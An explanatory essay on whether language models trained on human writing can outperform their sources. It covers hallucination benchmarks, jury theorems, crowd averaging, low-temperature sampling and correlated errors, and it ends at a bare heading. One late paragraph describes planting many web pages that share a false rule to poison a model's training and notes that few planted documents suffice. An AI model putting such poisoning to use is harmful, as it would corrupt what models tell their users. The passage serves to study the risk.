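# Whether AI Trained on Human Writing Can Be More Reliable Than Its Sources, and Whose Judgement Should Count as True

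## The question, and what "more reliable than its sources" can mean

Large language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their information from text that people wrote, including encyclopaedias, textbooks, court reports, forum arguments and advertisements. The writers were often wrong, some because they repeated a popular mistake and some because they were arguing for a side. Can a system that learned from them be right more often than they were, and if so, how? A harder question is whose judgement should set the standard of truth that we need in order to call one answer better than another.

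Each person or document whose statements are in the training text is a source, and the whole text is the corpus. Sources provide what philosophers call testimony, which is what someone says or writes, taken as a reason to believe it. A model trained only on text has only testimony to learn from. Most human beliefs also rest on testimony (few people have measured the distance to the Sun), but people can sometimes check a claim by looking for themselves.

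### How a model learns from text

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece the author really wrote becomes a little more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can estimate what people tend to write in a given context. If 90 out of 100 writers name Bern as the capital of Switzerland and 10 name Zurich, a well-fitted model gives Bern a probability of about 0.9 and Zurich about 0.1, even though nothing in the training procedure marks Bern as the correct answer.

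Post-training comes afterwards and shapes the model's answers. Developers train the model on good answers written by paid writers, reward it for answers that people rate highly, or check its answers automatically, for example by running a program it has written. An answer or rating attached to a training or test item is a label. The set of answers that developers treat as correct, in training or in testing, is the ground truth, and the ground truth of a particular test is its answer key. A set of answers becomes ground truth because someone decided to use it that way, whether or not the answers are true.

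A model can be less reliable than its corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to errors even when the corpus contains none. The proof compares writing valid statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Writing is harder because it involves implicitly judging every candidate sentence, and the proof shows that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it is used for sorting. For some facts, sorting is nearly impossible. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no way to work out one that rarely appears in the corpus. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to invent answers on at least 20% of them. The result applies to models that fit the corpus well. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything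 would make no errors, but it would fit the corpus badly because people don't write that way.

### Errors and admissions of ignorance

The reliability of a source or system is how often it is right on a stated class of questions, with a penalty for confident wrong answers. The class has to be stated because an excellent hydrologist may be unreliable on tax law. The penalty is needed because a confident wrong answer does more harm than an admission of ignorance. If a pharmacist admits to not knowing a dose, the customer can look it up instead of relying on a wrong one.

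Ordinary exam marking doesn't account for this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a candidate whose guess has probability $p$ of being right gains $p$ on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so guessing is better whenever $p > 0$. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one indicates when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on most of the tests that developers compete on, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why confident falsehoods survive post-training. If each wrong answer loses a point, the average gain from guessing becomes $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

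Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test on that principle for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software, which models answered without any search tool and with an instruction to answer only if confident. Two of its measures are:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

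$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Leading models differed widely on it in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate counts only questions the model failed to get right, so its wrong answers made up much less than 59% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, which shows that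 a model can know a great deal and still often give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

Any ranking of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 by reliability depends on a penalty for errors, whether or not the person ranking them chose it knowingly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. Its published net score was 54. Opus had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% wrongly. Opus was therefore right more often than Carbon, but also wrong nearly four times as often. Carbon is more reliable if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, but Opus comes out ahead if the penalty is less than about 0.6 of that.

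The hallucination rate also doesn't rank models by reliability. In the standings for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated edition of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Its hallucination rate is thus close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, even though it has the best net score. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

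A reader also can't pick out the guesses by their tone. In the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Whether an answer was hedged was poor evidence of whether it was right, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong and so were 40% of unhedged ones.

### The imitation argument

There is a short argument that a model trained on human text can never be more reliable than the people who wrote it:

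1. Training makes the model copy what its sources wrote.
2. A perfect copy performs exactly as well as the original.
3. An imperfect copy performs worse.
4. So the model can at best equal its sources.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) opens with a version of this reasoning to test it. The reasoning is appealing because we wouldn't expect a model that learned only to imitate one astrologer to be reliable about astronomy.

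The claim that training is copying is roughly true of pretraining, but less true of post-training, where developers reward answers for being good rather than for resembling anyone's. Even in pretraining, predicting a text can take more knowledge than its author had. The online essay *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* uses the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night without finding the law behind its path. A model would predict Brahe's next entry better the more it had learned about how planets move, even if Brahe didn't know it himself. Training rewards this knowledge but may not produce it, and the essay notes that studies of models trained on orbital trajectories found them failing to apply Newton's mechanics.

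The weaker spot is the word "original". The parrot learned from a single astrologer, but a language model learns from millions of writers who contradict one another. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that developers train a model to mimic a group of people, each with their own abilities and biases. "As good as the original" therefore has no clear meaning until someone says whether the original is the typical writer, the best writer, or the crowd taken together.

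### Four ways to beat human beings

The economist Tom Cunningham separated these possibilities. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives four definitions of superhuman performance. Write $a(q)$ for the correct answer to a question $q$, $m(q)$ for the model's answer and $h_i(q)$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $n$, and let $E$ stand for the average over all the questions. The model's error is $E[(a-m)^2]$, the average squared distance from the correct answer. In each sense, that error must be no greater than a particular human benchmark:

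- **Weak**, the average person's error: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$
- **Medium**, the error of the averaged answer: $E\big[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i)^2\big]$
- **Strong**, the error of the best single person: $\min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$
- **Super-strong**, the error of whoever is best on each question: $E\big[\min_i (a-h_i)^2\big]$

Suppose three guidebook writers, A, B and C, each give the heights in metres of three lighthouses.

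| | Correct height | A | B | C | Average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North light | 40 | 43 | 34 | 40 | 39 |
| Harbour light | 55 | 55 | 61 | 52 | 56 |
| South light | 30 | 33 | 30 | 21 | 28 |
| Average squared error | | 6 | 24 | 30 | 2 |

The weak benchmark is the average of 6, 24 and 30, which is 20. The medium benchmark is 2, because the writers' high and low figures for each lighthouse offset each other, as A's high figure and B's low one do for the north light. The strong benchmark is 6, the error of writer A. The super-strong benchmark is 0, since one of the three writers has the exact height for each lighthouse: C for the north light, A for the harbour and B for the south. A model that repeated A's figures would have an error of 6, so it would pass the weak test, tie with the best single writer and be less accurate than the averaged answer.

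Averaging beats the best writer in this table, but that depends on the particular numbers. The errors could stay the same size but all be overestimates, as might happen if all three writers liked to make lighthouses sound impressive. B would then give 46 for the north light, and C would give 58 for the harbour and 39 for the south. Each writer's error would be unchanged, so the weak, strong and super-strong benchmarks would stay at 20, 6 and 0. But the averages would become 43, 58 and 34, and their error would rise from 2 to about 11, so writer A would easily beat the average. This is why Cunningham says that the medium and strong senses cannot be ranked. Whether the crowd's average or its best member is harder to beat depends on whether people's errors point in different directions.

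Cunningham thinks imitation can readily reach the weak, medium and strong levels by smoothing out noise and combining different people's expertise, but that the super-strong level takes something more, such as inferring answers that nobody gave. That seems slightly too strict. If one person guesses a height 3 metres too high and another guesses 3 metres too low, their average is exactly right and beats both of them on that question. But when somebody already has the exact answer, as with all three lighthouses, averaging can at best match it.

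The imitation argument is correct about a model that perfectly copies an evenly mixed set of sources, at least when the model is compared with the best of them. In the lighthouse example, a model that copies the three writers perfectly gives each writer's figure a third of the time. Its expected error is 20, equal to the weak benchmark. It does better than B and C but worse than A. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if every source is equally likely to answer every question, a model that reproduces the mixture exactly never outperforms the best single source. They call outperforming that source "transcendence", which is close to Cunningham's strong sense.

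It fails if either condition is not met. A model can give its most probable answer every time instead of reproducing the mixture. This amounts to taking a vote among the sources, so an imperfect copy can be more reliable than a perfect one. Real crowds are also not evenly mixed. If each guidebook writer had described only the lighthouse whose height they had right, a perfect copy would make no errors and would be more reliable than any of the three writers.

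### Who supplies the correct answer

Each of the four formulas contains $a(q)$, the correct answer. We can make up the correct heights in an invented example, but a real test has to get its correct answers from someone. Jackson and colleagues took theirs from authoritative publications, which are also testimony, and used one model to draft the questions and another to mark the replies. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, when it announced the updated edition in October 2026, that it had revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions", which required someone to judge which questions those were.

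Cunningham noted that many tests use human labels as ground truth, so nobody would notice on such a test if a model overtook the people who wrote the labels. Suppose the only available answer key for the lighthouses is writer A's guidebook. A's measured error drops to zero, while a model that gives all three true heights gets a measured error of 6, which is really A's error counted against the model. The model can get a perfect score only by agreeing with A, including about the north light.

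## How independent errors cancel

The average of the three guidebook writers' figures was more accurate than any one of them because the high and low figures offset each other. Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, such as whether a defendant is guilty or which city is the capital of Switzerland. For those, a vote takes the place of averaging.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result about voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it, which has three premises:

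- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct option, and $p$ is greater than one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If all three hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

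Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three is correct if all three are right, which has probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The total is 78.4%. With eleven voters, it is about 92%.

Adding two voters to one shows why larger groups do better. The new voters change the verdict only if both disagree with the first. The chance that the first voter is wrong and both new voters are right is $0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.147$, while the chance that the first is right and both new voters are wrong is $0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.063$. The new voters therefore correct the verdict more often than they make it wrong, and the difference of 0.084 is the rise from 70% to 78.4%. Adding two voters to a larger group helps for the same reason. They can change the verdict only when the existing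 majority rests on a single vote, and they are then $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to correct an error as to cause one.

If $p$ is below one half, that ratio is below one and every addition makes the group less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a group of three reaches the correct verdict 35% of the time, a group of eleven does so about 25% of the time, and a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

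The size of the majority also matters, in a slightly surprising way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in. If the winning side leads by $d$ votes, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Opposing votes cancel, so the reliability of a particular result depends only on the lead. An 8–6 vote is therefore exactly as reliable as a 2–0 vote or a 501–499 vote.

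A model that "transcends" its sources has to beat the best of them, and a majority vote may not do that when some voters are better than others. Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 79% of the time, so a patient would do better listening to the first doctor alone. A larger group can make up for this. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that a majority of 51 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 92.6% of the time, slightly more often than the first doctor. Whether a vote outperforms the best source depends on how much better that source is than the rest, and on how many others there are.

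### Averaging estimates

For numerical answers there is an exact identity. Write $a$ for the correct answer, $h_i$ for the estimate of person $i$ out of $n$, and $\bar h$ for the average estimate. Then

$$(a-\bar h)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a-h_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2$$

The squared error of the crowd's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the crowd's average. The correct height of the north light is 40 metres, and the writers gave 43, 34 and 40. Their squared errors are 9, 36 and 0, which average 15. The estimates average 39 and differ from it by 4, 5 and 1, so their spread is $(16+25+1)/3 = 14$. The squared error of the average is therefore $15 - 14 = 1$, which matches the direct calculation, $(39-40)^2 = 1$.

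This follows from algebra alone, so it holds however inaccurate the individual writers are, and it doesn't guarantee that their average is accurate. In the version where all the writers exaggerated, B gave 46 for the north light instead of 34. The average individual error stayed at 15, but the spread fell to 6, so the squared error of the average rose to 9.

The most famous real example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The entrants, who included butchers and farmers, paid sixpence each and competed for prizes. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct several slips in the published figures. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. Their standard deviation was about 62 pounds, so the average squared error and the spread were both about 3,800,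 and the difference between them was zero.

There was some luck in that, since the middle guess, which Galton preferred to the average, was 11 pounds too high. Lecture slides by Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, include a formula for how large the crowd's error should be on average:

$$E\big[(a-\bar h)^2\big] = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{Cov}$$

$B$ is the crowd's average bias, its tendency to guess too high or too low. $\text{Var}$ measures how much a typical person's guess varies, and $\text{Cov}$ measures how much different people's errors vary together. When errors are independent, $\text{Cov}$ is zero, and the variance term shrinks as the crowd grows. If the 787 guessers had been unbiased and independent, their average would typically have missed by about 2 pounds ($62/\sqrt{787}$). But increasing $n$ doesn't remove the bias or the covariance, so shared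 errors remain however large the crowd is. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unbiasedness as essential to the result for averages and as its most suspicious premise.

A crowd's average answer is closer to the truth, on average, than an answer picked at random from the crowd. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that this holds for many ways of measuring error besides the squared distance. A language model that perfectly copies its sources is, in effect, picking one of their answers at random.

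### Why a perfect copy gains nothing

Zhang and colleagues worked this out formally for generative models, which learn to produce text, chess moves or images like those in their training data. They assume $k$ sources, which they call experts whether or not the sources are any good. Source $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. Each time a question comes up in the training data, every source is equally likely to be the one who answers it. The model that best predicts such data is the even mixture of the sources:

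$$\hat f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Each answer earns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write $R(f)$ for the average reward that $f$ earns on a set of test questions. Transcendence then means

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The proof that plain imitation never achieves this takes one line. The reward is linear in the probabilities, which means that mixing the sources mixes their rewards in the same proportions:

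$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect copy of the three guidebook writers did worse than writer A because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A bigger model or a longer corpus wouldn't change this, since the proof already allows for unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern.

### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

A model doesn't have to draw its answers in proportion to their probabilities, however. Developers can set a number called the temperature, $\tau$, which usually changes the probability $p(y)$ of each answer like this:

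$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1, which favours the likelier answers. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the likeliest answer approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit. Low-temperature sampling means sampling at a temperature close to 0.

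Suppose two local historians often write about a bridge that opened in 1884. Historian A tends to date the opening too early, and historian B too late. A model learns from equal amounts of their work.

| Answer | Historian A | Historian B | Even mixture | Mixture at temperature 0.5 | Mixture at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1884 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
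| 1894 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Each historian is right 40% of the time, and so is a model that copies the mixture. At a temperature of 0.1 the model is right 90% of the time, and near 0 it is always right, because it picks the most probable answer in the mixture, which is the one with the most votes. Lowering the temperature of a model trained on historian A alone would have made it worse, because A's most probable answer is 1874. Pooling the two historians makes the correct date the most probable answer, because they share that date but make different errors.

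Zhang and colleagues prove that if this most probable answer earns more reward than the best source, the model also earns more than the best source at every temperature below some threshold. They also show that one source can be enough if its errors are random slips. If a typist knows every date but sometimes hits a random key, the most probable date in their work is still the one they meant.

The model's probabilities reflect the share of sources that gave each answer, not the chance that the answer is right. A model that has learned from sources split 8–6 will give the leading answer a probability of about 57%, and so will a model whose sources split 800–600. But if the sources are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the leading answer has about a 15% chance of being wrong in the first case and almost none in the second.

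The comparison with voting is only approximate for long answers, because a language model writes in small pieces and applies the temperature to each piece in turn. Suppose 40% of writers say a company's head office is in Boston, 30% say San Francisco and 30% say San Diego. Boston wins a vote on whole answers. But 60% of the answers begin with "San", so a model that always picks the most likely next word will write "San" and then have to name one of the two less popular cities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this way of choosing words myopic for this kind of reason.

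One remedy is to have the model write many solutions and take the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, answered 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with one solution per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40. Further solutions added little, as we should expect, since voting moves the result towards the answer the model gives most often on each problem. This removes occasional mistakes, but it also makes the model more consistently wrong on problems where its most common answer is wrong.

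### The chess models

Chess is a convenient test of the theory because game results show who plays better without relying on anyone's opinion. Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess website that recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500.

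The models trained on games written as strings of moves in chess notation, each followed by the result. They were not given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. To rate a model, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

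At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither beat the best players it had learned from. With no change in training, each model overtook its sources only when it stopped reproducing their full range of moves. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating at any temperature.

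Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after the 1000-capped model's moves at a low temperature and at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Their explanation is that a weak player often plays sensibly until making a serious blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes the blunders. The vote doesn't produce brilliant chess, since even at the low temperature the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice only about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

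Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to less diverse data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. To check the diversity of the data, they measured how much players' choices varied in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500.

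This evidence fits the explanation but is fairly weak. It comes from three datasets, and positions that common come mainly from the opening and the endgame. Better players might also vary less because more of them find the good move. Alternatively, a rating of about 1500 may have been the highest such a small model could reach from notation alone. That would explain why two models rose to about that level and a third failed to pass it, regardless of how diverse their data was.

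The paper also reports that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to chess, though it doesn't show that those models outperformed the people who wrote the passages. A vote can only select an answer that some of the voters gave, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors. They say it gives no evidence of models finding solutions beyond those of human experts.

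### Many ways to be wrong

Condorcet's voters choose between two options, so every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong answer. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The two historians were also each right only 40% of the time, but pooling their work gave the correct date. This was possible because there were more than two dates to choose from, so their mistakes could split among different wrong dates.

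List and Goodin prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for any number of options, in which the option with the most votes wins even if it has no majority. The voters still have to be independent, but they no longer have to be right more than half the time. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the correct option wins then approaches 1. The table gives that probability for several cases, using List and Goodin's calculations. (The two-option row follows from their figures for voters who are right 60% of the time.)

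| Options | Chance of choosing each option, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

In the last row, each voter is wrong 70% of the time, and 301 of them together are wrong about 2% of the time. Adding voters reduces the error faster when the correct option has a larger lead over its closest rival. If each voter has a 26% chance of picking the correct option and chances of 25%, 25% and 24% of picking the other three, even 1,001 voters together choose the correct one slightly less than half the time.

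Abreu and colleagues tested a language model on sources that were wrong even more often. They call this kind of improvement "skill denoising". They took the structure of a real database of facts and used another model to replace the names with fictional ones, so that the model being tested could not have been trained on the answers already. The resulting fictional world had about 25,000 people, places and other things, and about 54,500 facts connecting them.

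They then created simulated experts. For each fact, an expert had a fixed chance of believing the truth, and otherwise believed a version with one name swapped for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The experts wrote 10 million short paragraphs, and Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on them. With 100 experts who were each right on only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

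For example, suppose the question is who directed a certain film, and the invented world has 1,000 people. About 20 of the 100 experts name the real director. The other 80 name people more or less at random, so hardly any wrong name gets more than one or two votes. The real director wins by a wide margin with about a fifth of the vote.

The number of experts matters in this experiment, not the number of paragraphs. Each expert's false beliefs stay fixed, unlike the typist's random keystrokes, so a million paragraphs by one expert would repeat the same mistakes. Adding experts helps because their mistakes are independent of each other. However, Abreu and colleagues built that independence into the simulation, and they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. The experiment shows that a language model can find the most common answer among scattered errors, but not how scattered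 the errors in a real corpus are.

Errors can cancel even when few sources are correct. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained programs to recognise handwritten digits, and for every correctly labelled example they added 100 with random labels. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, the correct digit gets about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit gets about 9.9%. The programs still recognised over 90% of new digits correctly, but the training set had to grow as the share of correct labels fell.

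*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on data in which half of the answers were correct and half followed false rules, and varied the number of false rules. Each model's score was how often it gave the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. With two false rules the score was 79%, and with five it was 86%. The correct answers didn't gain any probability overall. With five false rules they had about 42% of it, so a model that chose answers in proportion to their probability would have been wrong more often than right. The correct answer was usually more probable than a wrong one only because the remaining 58% was split among several wrong answers. When all the wrong answers followed a single consistent rule, the score was 47%, and larger models showed no preference for the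 truth either.

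## Errors that many sources share: misconceptions, bias and motivated reasoning

Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts could outvote one another's mistakes because each expert made different ones. Real writers have often read the same textbooks and seen the same films, and they copy from one another. When one writer makes a mistake, others are therefore more likely to have made it too, so a vote among them is less reliable than a vote among the same number of independent writers.

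### How many votes a crowd is worth

The correlation between two sources' errors, written $r$, is 0 if the errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose $n$ sources have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The covariance in Page's formula for a crowd's error is then $r$ times the variance, and the part of the crowd's squared error that isn't bias becomes

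$$\frac{\text{Var}}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

A crowd of $m$ independent sources would have $\text{Var}/m$ instead. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent sources that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 1,000 sources with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 100.9, so they count as about 10 independent sources. Adding more sources barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 10 here.

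| Correlation | 10 sources | 1,000 sources | 1,000,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If Galton's 787 fairgoers had been unbiased but had errors correlated at 0.1, their average would typically have missed the weight of the ox by about 20 pounds, instead of the 2 pounds expected if their errors were independent.

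The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes, because a vote's outcome also depends on how the errors cluster. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a very large group can still be almost certainly right if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Kaniovski (2008) proved that when votes are positively correlated, adding jurors can make a jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more helps.

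Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) argue in *Independent opinions?* that the meaning of independence depends on how people formed their opinions, including what evidence they shared. In their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they explain that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes but doesn't make the votes independent, because they still have common causes, such as the same witness reports or the same hot room. A theorist can restore independence by considering only cases where the common causes are the same, such as all trials with a convincing liar in the witness box. But jurors are usually wrong in those trials, so Condorcet's other premise, that each voter is right more often than not, is false there.

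Their own theorem assumes that misleading questions exist but are less common than correspondingly easy ones. Larger groups still do better, but they never become infallible. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the proportion of questions on which the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the proportion on which it points neither way.

Suppose each source has an 80% chance of being right on eight questions out of ten, but only a 20% chance on the other two, which are misleading. A single source is right 68% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd is right 80% of the time, because it gets all the ordinary questions right and all the misleading ones wrong. The size of the majority doesn't help identify the misleading questions, because the crowd splits about 80 to 20 on every question. The larger side is right four times out of five whether there are a thousand sources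 or a billion. If the sources were independent, a lead that large would make an error practically impossible.

### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors are honest misconceptions. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because someone they had no reason to doubt told them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people get wrong because of such misconceptions, and tested the language models of the time on them. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. "I don't know" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

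Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger model was better at predicting what people write, and people write that smashing a mirror brings bad luck.

These figures overstate how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues discarded draft questions that it consistently got right. The figures are also out of date. Most of the models tested had only been pretrained, and Lin and colleagues expected that training models to do something other than imitate text would help more than making them larger. Chatbots now routinely answer that breaking a mirror does not bring bad luck. But the questions and answers have been public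 for five years, and the web has many articles debunking famous myths, so a high score today would be weak evidence that a model avoids misconceptions nobody has corrected yet.

Copying can spread an error among people who never considered the question. In a handbook chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. If independent voters are right with probability $p$, a huge majority remains almost certain to be right as long as the probability of copying is below

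$$1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

For voters who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. Suppose a third of a million writers copy one encyclopaedia article and the rest make up their own minds. If the article is wrong, only 70% of the remaining two thirds are right, or about 47% of the total, so the majority is wrong. If the article is right, so is the majority. The majority is therefore as reliable as the article, even though two thirds of the writers didn't copy it.

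Publication bias can produce a shared error from independent work. Suppose 40 laboratories test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. About two will find one. If journals prefer positive results and the other 38 laboratories don't publish, the literature will contain two papers in favour of the drug and none against it. The average of all 40 results would have been close to zero, but the corpus contains only the two positive ones. Low-temperature sampling favours the most common answers, so it can't recover a correct answer that no paper in the corpus reports.

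The people who write the most about a subject may also be the ones who are most wrong about it. Suppose 95 people know the answer to a question and mention it once each, while five enthusiasts for a false theory post about it 200 times each. The false answer makes up 91% of the text. If source $i$ contributes an amount of text $w_i$, the effective number of sources, even if they are independent, is

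$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this example, 100 people count as 6. The enthusiasts needn't be less accurate than other people in general, as long as they write most about the thing they have wrong. That seems likely for some subjects, such as the Moon landings. Someone who thinks they were faked has a lot to write about, while someone who thinks they happened may never bring them up. Deleting duplicate passages from the corpus doesn't remove the same claim written in different words.

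Anyone with enough web pages can create such an imbalance on purpose. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov varied how many of the solutions in a model's training data followed the same false rule. When 60% did, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, in 90%. Krestnikov compares such rules to the planted text studied in data-poisoning research, and cites a 2025 finding that the number of planted documents an attacker needs is nearly constant regardless of corpus size. If that holds for ordinary factual claims too, a larger corpus gives little protection.

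### Motivated reasoning

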